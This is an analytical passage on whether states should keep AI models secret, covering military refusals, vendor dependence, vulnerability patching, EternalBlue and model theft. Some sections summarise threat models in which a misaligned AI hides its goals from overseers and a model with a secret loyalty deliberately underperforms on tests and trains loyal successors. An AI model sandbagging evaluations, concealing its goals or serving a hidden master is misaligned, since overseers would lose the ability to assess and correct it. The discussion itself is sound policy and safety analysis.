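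The veterans deliberately picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in an ordinary week. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Refusals were uncommon overall, and leading commercial models such as GPT-4o almost never refused. But Johns and colleagues screened out violent wording and asked about the rules rather than how to carry out an attack. Some of the few refusals were on questions about when troops may fire, where terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger a model's safety training.

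The two studies are consistent, since a commercial model will probably explain the law of war to an officer but refuse to answer a soldier's questions about explosives.

Military fine-tuning doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing. EdgeRunner's model based on gpt-oss-20b refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, against 97% for the original. Some refusals are easier to remove because they come from filters around the model, not from its weights. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that such filters caused the blank replies Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 12.8% of the questions.

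A state can also ask the company to make the changes, and at least one company has done so, with Claude Gov. It is less clear how far a company will go. OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to "minimal refusal rates". However, Biddle also obtained a paper dated 6 February and signed by both sides that appears to accept a contract version with the same number as the disputed document.

A harder objection to the word "lawful" is that the law is sometimes unclear or out of date, and a company's refusal may then be the only thing that makes officials stop and argue the point. Caitlin Kalinowski, a robotics engineer who resigned from OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", Ma reports. A defender of the Pentagon would answer that courts and elected officials should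 settle such questions, not a software supplier halfway through an operation. This is a fair answer if the courts and officials know what the model is doing, but the more secret the model is, the less likely they are to know.

Refusals give a state a reason to want a government version of a model and to keep it from the public, since criminals would also like a model that seldom refuses. But they aren't a reason to hide that the model exists. Anthropic announced that Claude Gov refuses less often, and the announcement didn't make the model less useful.

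### A vendor can cut off access

Michael also worried about depending on one developer. He told the podcast that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how much they relied on Anthropic and that they had no alternative. He feared that a rogue developer could "poison" a model so that it made things up on purpose or ignored instructions.

Michael's own remedy was to buy from more companies. "I need redundancy," he said, and the Pentagon then reached agreements with seven other companies. He later told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. The same reasoning counts against a state relying on a single model it has trained itself.

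Having several suppliers has its limits. They all operate under the same national laws and compete for the same engineers, who may object to the same uses. Switching also takes time, which is a problem in a war if people have to go without a tool they depend on. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move about 90% of its classified work off Claude, and kept using Claude in the war with Iran in the meantime.

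The US military may not have depended heavily on Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. If it had stopped working, analysts would have had to read more documents themselves, but missiles would still have launched. Losing access would matter more if armed forces gave models more to do. So far, the government has caused its own losses of access. It chose to drop Claude, and its export order cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5.

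A state could protect itself from a cut-off by buying a copy of the weights, and the right to keep running them, under a public contract. If it worries about poisoned weights, it has more reason to train the model itself, though it would then face the risk of a rogue employee of its own. Neither option requires secrecy, since a state could announce a model just as states announce the warships they build for themselves.

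### Publication helps rivals

A company or state that has made a model with unusual hacking skills can lose its advantage in several ways. According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), Michael said in June 2026 that he was worried about the "cyber weapons" AI companies were releasing, and gave Mythos as an example. Mythos was a restricted model, so his worry evidently didn't depend on public access.

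What a rival gains depends on what the owner makes public. If the owner publishes the weights, the rival has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. If the owner only sells access, the rival can't copy the weights but can still collect the model's answers and use them to train its own model. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the original model's skill without the cost of developing it. Amaya and McDonald recommend that agencies use the same technique to make less sensitive copies of secret models.

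Keeping the model off the market prevents rivals from simply downloading it and makes distillation much harder, at least while nobody steals the weights. But a rival can still prepare without access to the model if it has a reliable report of what the model can do. If it knows that the model can quickly find flaws in a common type of router, for example, it can replace the routers, disconnect its most important systems or start its own search for flaws.

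Some evidence suggests that rivals react this way. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented his company's tools as a response to Mythos, which 360 had presumably never used. He warned of "one-sided transparency", in which Americans scan Chinese systems for flaws while China can't see the flaws in American systems, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. Because 360 has a commercial interest, the speech is better evidence of how people discussed Mythos in China than of why the company built its tools.

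Of the six arguments, this one gives the clearest reason to hide a model's existence. An agency that wants to use a model against a particular network benefits if the network's owners don't know what to prepare for. But the benefit may be small, because rivals can already see what public and restricted models do, and a careful defender will assume that a hostile agency has something at least as good. An undisclosed model would surprise such a defender only if it were well ahead of the public frontier or unusually good at one thing. An agency that has only fine-tuned a commercial model might gain very little by hiding it.

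### Secrecy buys time to patch

Defenders with a capable model can find flaws so that software makers can fix them before attackers have an equally good model. Most of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it this way. The US government has taken up part of the idea. Stassis reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that involves AI companies.

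The value of the head start depends on how long the defender takes to fix flaws and how long the rival takes to catch up. Suppose the defender's model finds a flaw today, and it takes *m* months to write a fix and install it on every affected machine. The rival gets an equally good model after *n* months and immediately finds the same flaw. If *n* is larger than *m*, every machine has already been fixed. If *n* is smaller, the machines without the fix are exposed for *m* − *n* months. With no lead, the exposure would have lasted *m* months, so the lead shortens it by *n* or *m* months, whichever is smaller.

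| Lead (*n*) | Patching time (*m*) | Months exposed | Months saved by the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows that once *n* exceeds *m*, a longer lead gives no further protection against that flaw, though it does help with flaws the defender finds later. With an eight-month lead and a three-month patching time, every flaw the defender finds in the first five months is patched before the rival catches up. A flaw found at the end of month six stays open for one month after the rival catches up. So a defender with time to spare should keep searching, while one who is short of time would do better to speed up patching than to keep the model secret for longer.

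The Decoder reports that Jie Tang, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the Chinese developer Z.ai, estimated that a Chinese model of the same class as Mythos would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. As a rough guess, this puts *n* for Mythos at less than nine months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tang builds competing models, so he may be optimistic. But the lead could be shorter than his estimate implies, because it ends when any attacker gets the skill, whether from a Chinese laboratory, a careless American company or a stolen copy.

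The value of *m* varies between systems. A web browser that updates itself may need days, while a power station's control system may have to wait for the next planned shutdown. If 90% of machines have the fix within three months and the rest take two years, an eight-month lead protects the 90% but leaves the rest exposed for sixteen months. Those remaining machines may include the ones that matter most.

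The simple model also leaves out that a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out the flaw from what changed, without any advanced model. The lead therefore gives full protection only until the fix comes out. After that, the machines' owners have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. One reply is that working backwards from a fix takes effort, and few attackers could do it for hundreds of fixes at once.

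The argument holds only if whoever has the model reports the flaws. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep some of them for its own operations, in which case nobody patches them and the lead gives no protection. Even an agency that wants every flaw fixed has to tell the software makers. It can do so without mentioning a model, but a sudden run of good reports from one source would make people wonder whether it had one. Patching therefore works better when many defenders can use a restricted model than when a single agency keeps one secret.

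### Rivals will build such models anyway

The last argument is that restraint is pointless. If a rival will have a powerful cyber model whatever the state does, a state that holds back only ensures that it goes without one. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, opened its January strategy memo by quoting the president's policy to "sustain and enhance America's global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance". Zhou made the same case for China, telling his audience in Beijing that a weapon able to shift the balance of attack and defence "must not be left solely in the hands of others". He estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones, and said China couldn't wait for its models to catch up before it began searching for flaws.

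The argument's weak point is its assumption that rivals would build these models anyway. Zhou justified his programme by pointing to Mythos and to the American export ban on Fable 5, which he took as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. If he meant it, 360's effort was partly a reaction to American actions, and a rival that reacts might also slow down if the other side did. But neither government could easily verify that the other had stopped, and commercial competition would keep advancing the models' skills even if both did. A state can therefore judge that going without such a model is the bigger risk, even if it isn't certain that its rival is building one.

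This argument supports having a model but doesn't by itself justify hiding one. Zhou didn't argue for secrecy. He announced his tools from a conference stage and compared them to nuclear weapons, which deter only an enemy who knows about them. A state that wanted a model mainly to deter attacks would have to let its rivals know about it. It would have a reason to hide the model only if it also planned to break into a rival's networks, because a rival that knew about the model could repair them first.

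## The case against secret government models

Critics of secret models object to a small group deciding alone what to do with a dangerous model. Most don't want the weights published, since they accept that some models are too dangerous for everyone to have. They worry that too few people would check a very capable general model for dangerous behaviour, and that whoever controlled it might be able to take over the state. Two other worries apply to any model that is good at hacking, even if it is mediocre at everything else. The agency might keep the software flaws it found secret instead of reporting them, and somebody might steal the model.

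### Too few people to check the model

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the argument about checking. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company to build AGI and hide it for months while using it to develop better systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He thinks they would tell the White House, because a president who already knew would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

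A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, that this group believes to be safe. Staff can find and correct misalignment that shows up in the system's behaviour, but in other cases the system tries to hide it. If such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. He compares the problem with rocketry, where rockets still explode even though engineers can calculate their flights from well-understood physical laws. AI developers have no such laws for predicting which goals a model will learn.

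He proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do and letting outside researchers study them, while keeping the weights secure. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. If people examine a model independently and each has a 1% chance of spotting a particular hidden fault, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 26% with 30 people and 95% with 300. The real gain would be smaller because researchers share methods and blind spots, though a few dozen colleagues in one building probably share more of them than outsiders do.

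Officials would reply that every extra person who knows about a project could leak it. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but he thinks officials exaggerate this harm. He expects the Chinese government to learn about such a project anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If so, secrecy would hide the project mainly from Americans. He isn't confident about any of this, and he used to believe that openness would do more harm than good.

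Having too few people to check a model can also cause harm when the model is an ordinary one. If a model that sorts intercepted phone calls misinterprets a dialect, only the people with access to it can notice. The model isn't trying to hide its mistakes and can't act by itself, so the harm depends on what officials do with its answers, but they could still kill the wrong person.

### Whether cleared insiders can do the checking

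An agency can answer that its own cleared staff will test the model and can examine its weights and training data, which outsiders rarely see. Crowds of reviewers can also miss things. Mythos found flaws in widely used open-source code, one of them 27 years old, that many experts and millions of automated tests had missed. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, concludes in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that machines as well as people need to review code. A small team with a strong tool can evidently outdo a crowd at finding software flaws, but the same may not be true of finding hidden goals in a model.

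Outsiders have nevertheless corrected or added to what insiders said about their models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the severity ratings they checked, but not how often the model raised false alarms. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out this gap in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security. Independent researchers had found that similar models caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible, nonexistent flaws in correct code. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, which suggests that Mythos was less far ahead than it seemed, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it. Amazon also reported the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

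In each case the outsiders could use the model or a similar one, or could at least read its developer's claims. They could do none of this with an undisclosed model well ahead of the public frontier. But these cases don't show outsiders finding a dangerous goal in a model that insiders had judged safe, so they support only part of Kokotajlo's argument.

Schneier and Lie also worry about missing expertise. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos mainly to the makers of the most widely used software. Specialists in medical devices, industrial control systems or regional banking software know those systems far better than Anthropic's engineers do, and an attacker with the same knowledge could use Mythos to break into those systems. An agency could give such specialists clearance, but it would have to know in advance which ones it needed.

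Getting that clearance takes a long time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that a standard US government background check can take months or even years. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators might be unable to complete the checks on many of them. Other researchers might not want the job. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research organisation RAND on how to protect model weights, replied that the strictest rules only need to apply to small groups working directly on the frontier models.

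Evaluators might be easier to recruit than the people who build models, because many of them only need to question a model and don't need access to its weights. If a model is restricted but publicly known, its developer can let uncleared researchers do this over a monitored connection. If the model's existence is secret, inviting them would reveal it. Every evaluator then needs clearance and none can publish their findings, which would put off many academics.

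### Power that nobody else can see

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers often refuse to help with a coup, and officials sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. If AI systems did their work, nobody would be left to refuse. Leaders could openly build systems that obeyed only them. They could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the state but worked for one person. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that was better than any human expert at hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy.

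Davidson and colleagues also estimate how many artificial workers one organisation could control. They use a forecast that the largest AI company will have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030. At 40% of full speed, these would perform roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker.

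Secrecy would make planted loyalties and exclusive access harder to discover. Outside auditors might have weaker AI than the project they were auditing, or lack access to its training data. A leader could tell a loyal model to do badly in tests, so that nobody else knew how capable it was. That model could then train its successors to be loyal to the same person, and an army could eventually deploy one of them without knowing about its loyalty.

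Much of this depends on how far ahead a secret project could get. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. Keeping a model secret for four months would then open a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If progress doesn't speed up like this, competitors will probably stay close enough to act as a check. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of groups training very expensive models has grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty since, but they expect rising costs to drive most of them out. They also warn that a government could gain a lead of many years by merging the leading projects.

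The argument doesn't apply to a model that is good at only one thing. Davidson and colleagues state that all three dangers require AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. They also thought that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time.

Another reply is that the problem is exclusive control, not secrecy, since a president with sole control of a publicly known model would be just as dangerous. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, and want developers to share their models' capabilities with several independent groups and armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. But legislators and courts can hardly require these measures for a model they don't know exists.

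A weaker version of the argument applies to narrow models. Unit 8200's Arabic model helps a small group search through other people's private conversations, which doesn't take superhuman AI. Courts can't rule on a search they haven't been told about. Governments could address this by telling judges and legislators about such models in private, without disclosing them to the public.

### EternalBlue

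The arguments about hoarded flaws and about theft both draw on the case of EternalBlue, a program the NSA built to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Such programs are called exploits. Most of the public account of how the agency used EternalBlue comes from unnamed former employees who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017. The NSA did not comment for the Post's report, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

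The former employees said that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. It often crashed the target's computer, which earned it the nickname "EternalBlueScreen", and at first hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another said it was "like fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it.

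In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA exploits online. Former officials said these were identical to tools taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had allegedly removed almost the entire library, but it was unclear how the group had got them. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, the Shadow Brokers released another bundle of tools on 14 April, which included EternalBlue. Anyone who hadn't installed the patch was now exposed to a ready-made exploit that even a novice could use.

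On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. Buchanan attributes the attack to North Korea. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. A security researcher activated a kill switch that evening, but WannaCry had already reached the National Health Service. According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run health services in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

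The Russian military launched NotPetya against Ukraine in June. It made the data on infected machines unusable and spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide through the Windows flaw that the leak had exposed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about three months earlier. The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The Danish shipping company Maersk spent about $300 million recovering from it, and Buchanan estimates that the total damage probably exceeded $10 billion.

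### Flaws kept for attack leave everyone open

Schneier argued in May 2017 that an agency that finds a software flaw can exploit it or have it fixed, but not both (*Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier on Security). A country's enemies, hospitals and armed forces all use the same software. A former NSA employee said that if a target had turned the agency's EternalBlue exploit against the United States, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

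The NSA's defenders answer that it reports most of the flaws it finds. American officials have said that it discloses about 90% of them, under a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the agency, said that disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". The defenders also think that many of the flaws the agency keeps secret are unlikely to be discovered by anyone else.

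Estimates of the rediscovery rate conflict. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues studied more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that other people rediscover 15 to 20% of them within a year. RAND researchers used a smaller, different set and got less than 6%. The table shows what these rates, if constant, imply over longer or shorter periods.

| Time the agency keeps a flaw | Chance of rediscovery at 6% a year | At 15% a year | At 20% a year |
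|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 1 year | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 years | 27% | 56% | 67% |

Real rediscovery rates probably fall over time, because people find the easiest flaws first. But even RAND's figure implies a roughly one-in-four chance that someone else would find a flaw the agency kept for as long as EternalBlue. Schneier proposed a six-month limit on keeping a flaw, with a possible six-month extension.

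Both studies predate AI models that are good at finding flaws. Such models probably speed up rediscovery, because two groups with similar models will tend to find some of the same flaws. Anthropic warned that adversaries could match Mythos within six to twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026). Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's hacking unit, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that every collection of code had become "a liability with a clock on it". A model also increases the number of flaws an agency keeps secret. An agency that finds 100 flaws a year and reports 90% of them keeps 10, but if a model raises the total to 5,000, the same policy leaves 500 unreported and unfixed.

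But a plentiful supply also makes each flaw less valuable to the agency. Schneier wanted the United States to use a steady stream of new flaws and have each one fixed soon after, which a good model would make much easier. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he points out that the Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed with Mythos will never again be available to attackers.

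This objection applies to hacking models of any size, but it concerns what an agency does with the flaws it finds. The NSA could hoard flaws it found with Mythos, whose existence is public, and an agency with a secret model could report every flaw it found. Hiding flaws and hiding models are still likely to go together, since a government that plans to attack has the clearest reason to hide its model, as Buchanan also points out.

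### What a thief would gain

Like an exploit, a model can be copied without its owner knowing, and the owner can't take the copy back. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that a hacking group of the same name was using the Equation Group's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Equation Group is security researchers' name for hackers linked to the NSA, and CERT-EU describes Buckeye as Chinese. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, think Buckeye copied one exploit from network traffic. They have strong evidence that a second Chinese group had the actual exploit files.

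A more recent case is Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it from a surveillance company's customer in February 2025 to suspected Russian spies that summer, and then to criminals in China who used it to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands and doesn't name its maker. The evidence that it is American comes from a security company's reading of the code and from two unnamed former employees of the defence contractor L3Harris, whom Schneier cites in his blog post *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

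Press reports suggest that the leak began with an employee of the contractor's hacking division. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Peter Williams sold eight exploit components to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. It doesn't mention Coruna, so his connection to the leak is only an inference. But his conviction shows that a senior, trusted insider at such a company could steal secret tools for three years.

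A stolen model would be harder to defend against than a stolen exploit. Microsoft fixed the flaw that EternalBlue used, and people who installed the update in time were protected from it. No single update can protect people from a stolen model, because the thief can use it to look for new flaws. The agency that lost the model could report every flaw it had found with its own copy and keep searching for more, but the thief might still find some first. If the model was secret, the agency might also have to admit that it existed and had been stolen before software makers understood why the fixes were urgent.

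In other respects a model is harder to steal and use than an exploit. An exploit reaches the target's computer whenever an agency uses it, so the target may be able to capture it. If the agency uses its model only to find flaws, the weights can stay on its own machines. A frontier model also needs a lot of compute to run, so the thief is more likely to be a rival state than the kind of gang that could use EternalBlue. Smaller groups might benefit later if the state distilled the stolen model into cheaper ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could do this with models stolen from American companies.

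Supporters of secrecy can argue that it makes theft less likely, because fewer people know about the model and the agency can keep it off the internet. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. Isolation helps, but it doesn't stop insiders. After the contractor Edward Snowden took a huge number of documents from the NSA in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve the riskiest tasks. Three years later the Shadow Brokers were publishing the agency's tools, though it is unclear whether they were stolen before or after the new rule.

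The Cipher Brief's article also warns that American leaders might learn about a company's powerful internal model only after Chinese hackers had stolen it. It proposes that the government learn about such models early and help protect them, so it doesn't argue against having them.

A stolen model, like any undisclosed model, would cause the most surprise if it were well ahead of the best public models, because it could then find flaws that no defender had the tools to find first.

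## The case that companies, not governments, have the best models

Sceptics doubt that any state has secretly trained a model better than the best public ones. They accept that a state could hide a mediocre model, and that officials can probably use company models with fewer safeguards than the public gets. But a government that uses a company's model isn't ahead of the company. To get ahead, it would need many chips, some of the few people who can train frontier models, and the money to pay for both. Private companies have most of these, and sceptics think no state could move enough of them into a secret project without somebody noticing.

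### Chips, researchers and money

American developers have made every publicly known frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. This record doesn't rule out a hidden model, but it does show how hard it is to catch up. Chinese companies can recruit openly and study every American release, and they are still behind. An American agency could get chips more easily, because US export controls wouldn't restrict it, but it would have to hire in secret.

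The sceptics' argument is weakest on cost. A single model costs far less than the trillion-dollar programme they sometimes picture, which no government could hide. AI Frontiers put the cost of a frontier training run at nearly $1 billion in August 2025, and all of OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024. A large state could plausibly find a few billion dollars in a classified budget, particularly if it spread the cost over several years.

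A state laboratory would find it hard to recruit AI researchers unnoticed, because they move between companies and talk to each other. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck reports that he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. The laboratory would have to recruit from the same circle, and former colleagues might notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing. It would also need chips, which come from a handful of suppliers, and the buildings and power to run them, which are hard to hide.

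Officials often talk as if companies have the best models. In May 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for American intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). His committee oversees secret programmes, so he is more likely than most people to know about a better government model if one existed. But he couldn't have mentioned it in public, and an agency that had one would still want to test what the companies were about to sell.

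The agencies' actions are better evidence. Cyber Command reportedly rushed to put commercial models on its most sensitive networks, and the NSA was using Mythos for work that a better model of its own could have done. A project known to only a few people could still exist, but most of the government's hackers would then be working without the government's best tool, which would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

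### What an open national project could command

A state that didn't try to hide could do much more. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine an American government project that pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year when they wrote, and spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

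They estimate the largest possible training run in two ways. The first assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going on costs other than hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more processing power each year. It also assumes that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using a low-precision number format that doubles that top speed. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

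Berg and Ho's second method starts from the number of chips. They extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume the project takes over most AI chips in the United States. By the end of 2027 it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, roughly 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025. In 100 days these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, around 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025 and about two years ahead of the trend.

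The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is manageable, because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They expect chips to run short before power does.

Berg and Ho's estimate assumes ample money and political support. It also leaves out the rise in chip prices that such a large buyer would cause. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Before a run of this size, engineers would have to do smaller trial runs, which take time even when money is plentiful. Berg and Ho don't predict that the project will happen, and they take no firm position on how secret it would be.

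The calculation supports the sceptics more than it might seem to, because the government could overtake the companies largely by taking their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing chips would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. A covert project couldn't get ahead this way, because the companies would notice. It would have to compete with them to buy chips and keep its purchases small enough to escape notice.

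### How likely a government-led project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy tried to estimate the probability of a government-led project. The experts had collectively worked for the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

The organisers asked participants to assume that, by the end of 2035, an American developer builds the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times faster, and to estimate how likely it is that this developer is a government-led project. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model. Buying a company's model afterwards or regulating the company closely didn't count.

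Participants first gave probabilities and reasons on their own. They then saw each other's answers and data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements, and revised their forecasts. The organisers averaged the final answers instead of pushing for a consensus. The result was 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

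| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| A contract with one company | 9% |
| One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company forced to build the system | 3% |

A government laboratory working alone, the case closest to the secret project that sceptics find implausible, got only 4%. Four participants explained that government laboratories were far behind industry, especially in talent. Most of the other ways for the government to succeed depend on companies' staff and equipment.

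The historical data implied a higher probability of a state project than the participants had forecast. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects in the data and 57% of the dual-use technologies, but only 23% of the important AI models. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally gave a probability of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, though most raised them only slightly. Several thought that AI was advancing too fast for a slow-moving government to organise a project in time, or that the government would prefer to let companies build the system and buy it later.

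The 34% is the chance workshop participants gave that a government-led project would be first to build a particular future system. Such a project could be as public as Apollo, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a secret model exists. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, which makes about 16% overall, but even a project they controlled might not be secret. A state could also have a hidden model today that is far less capable than the system in the question.

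### The precedent from cryptography

People who suspect that governments are ahead have good historical examples. Intelligence agencies made at least two important discoveries in cryptography years before the academics who published them.

One was public-key encryption. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In a public-key system, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had worked out by 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method essentially the same as Cocks's in 1977. The evidence for this case is GCHQ's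 official disclosure of its work in December 1997.

The other discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the coded versions differ. Some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990 and found that DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM engineers who had designed DES, explained that IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret to avoid revealing a powerful technique, and it stayed secret for about 16 years.

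Someone looking for public proof of either discovery in 1975 would have found none. So a lack of public evidence doesn't by itself show that governments have no secret lead in AI. It is stronger evidence if such a lead would leave traces. These two discoveries left almost none, because a few people could carry them in their heads and test them with little hardware. The agencies also had first pick of mathematicians, because few other employers paid them to work on codes.

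Training a frontier model meets none of these conditions. It takes large numbers of chips running for months and many engineers to keep them working. The companies now have first pick of the talent, and universities around the world train people for the same work. A government with a lead in AI would also have to stay ahead of several rich companies working on the same problems, while the NSA and GCHQ had few serious competitors working in public.

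Ideas about how to train models are more like cryptography, since one person can think of them and a small group can keep them secret. Buck says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which are useful for predicting AI progress, before DeepMind published them. He also says OpenAI kept quiet for about ten months about the method behind o1, its first reasoning model. An agency could in principle make such a discovery, but the secrets Buck describes belonged to companies, and the one he dates lasted only months. Researchers also need a lot of compute to find out which ideas work, as Olmo 3's experiments and failed runs showed.

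The DES case suggests another possibility, in which a leading AI company makes a discovery and keeps it secret at the state's request. This would not require moving any chips or researchers to a secret laboratory, but many of the company's staff would have to keep the secret. There is no public evidence that this has happened. However, most of the sceptics' objections don't apply to this scenario, because they are about a state trying to catch up with the companies.

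### How far ahead companies' internal models are

Companies don't release their best models straight away either. The America First Policy Institute estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. That lead is far shorter than those in cryptography. Even a state that received every company's newest model on the day it was finished would be only about two months ahead of the public, and no further ahead than the companies that supplied the models.

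The delay has varied a lot between models. Buck reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and o1 stayed secret for about ten months. In August 2025, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI would not release its model with gold-medal mathematics skills for months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally, although few outsiders could use it.

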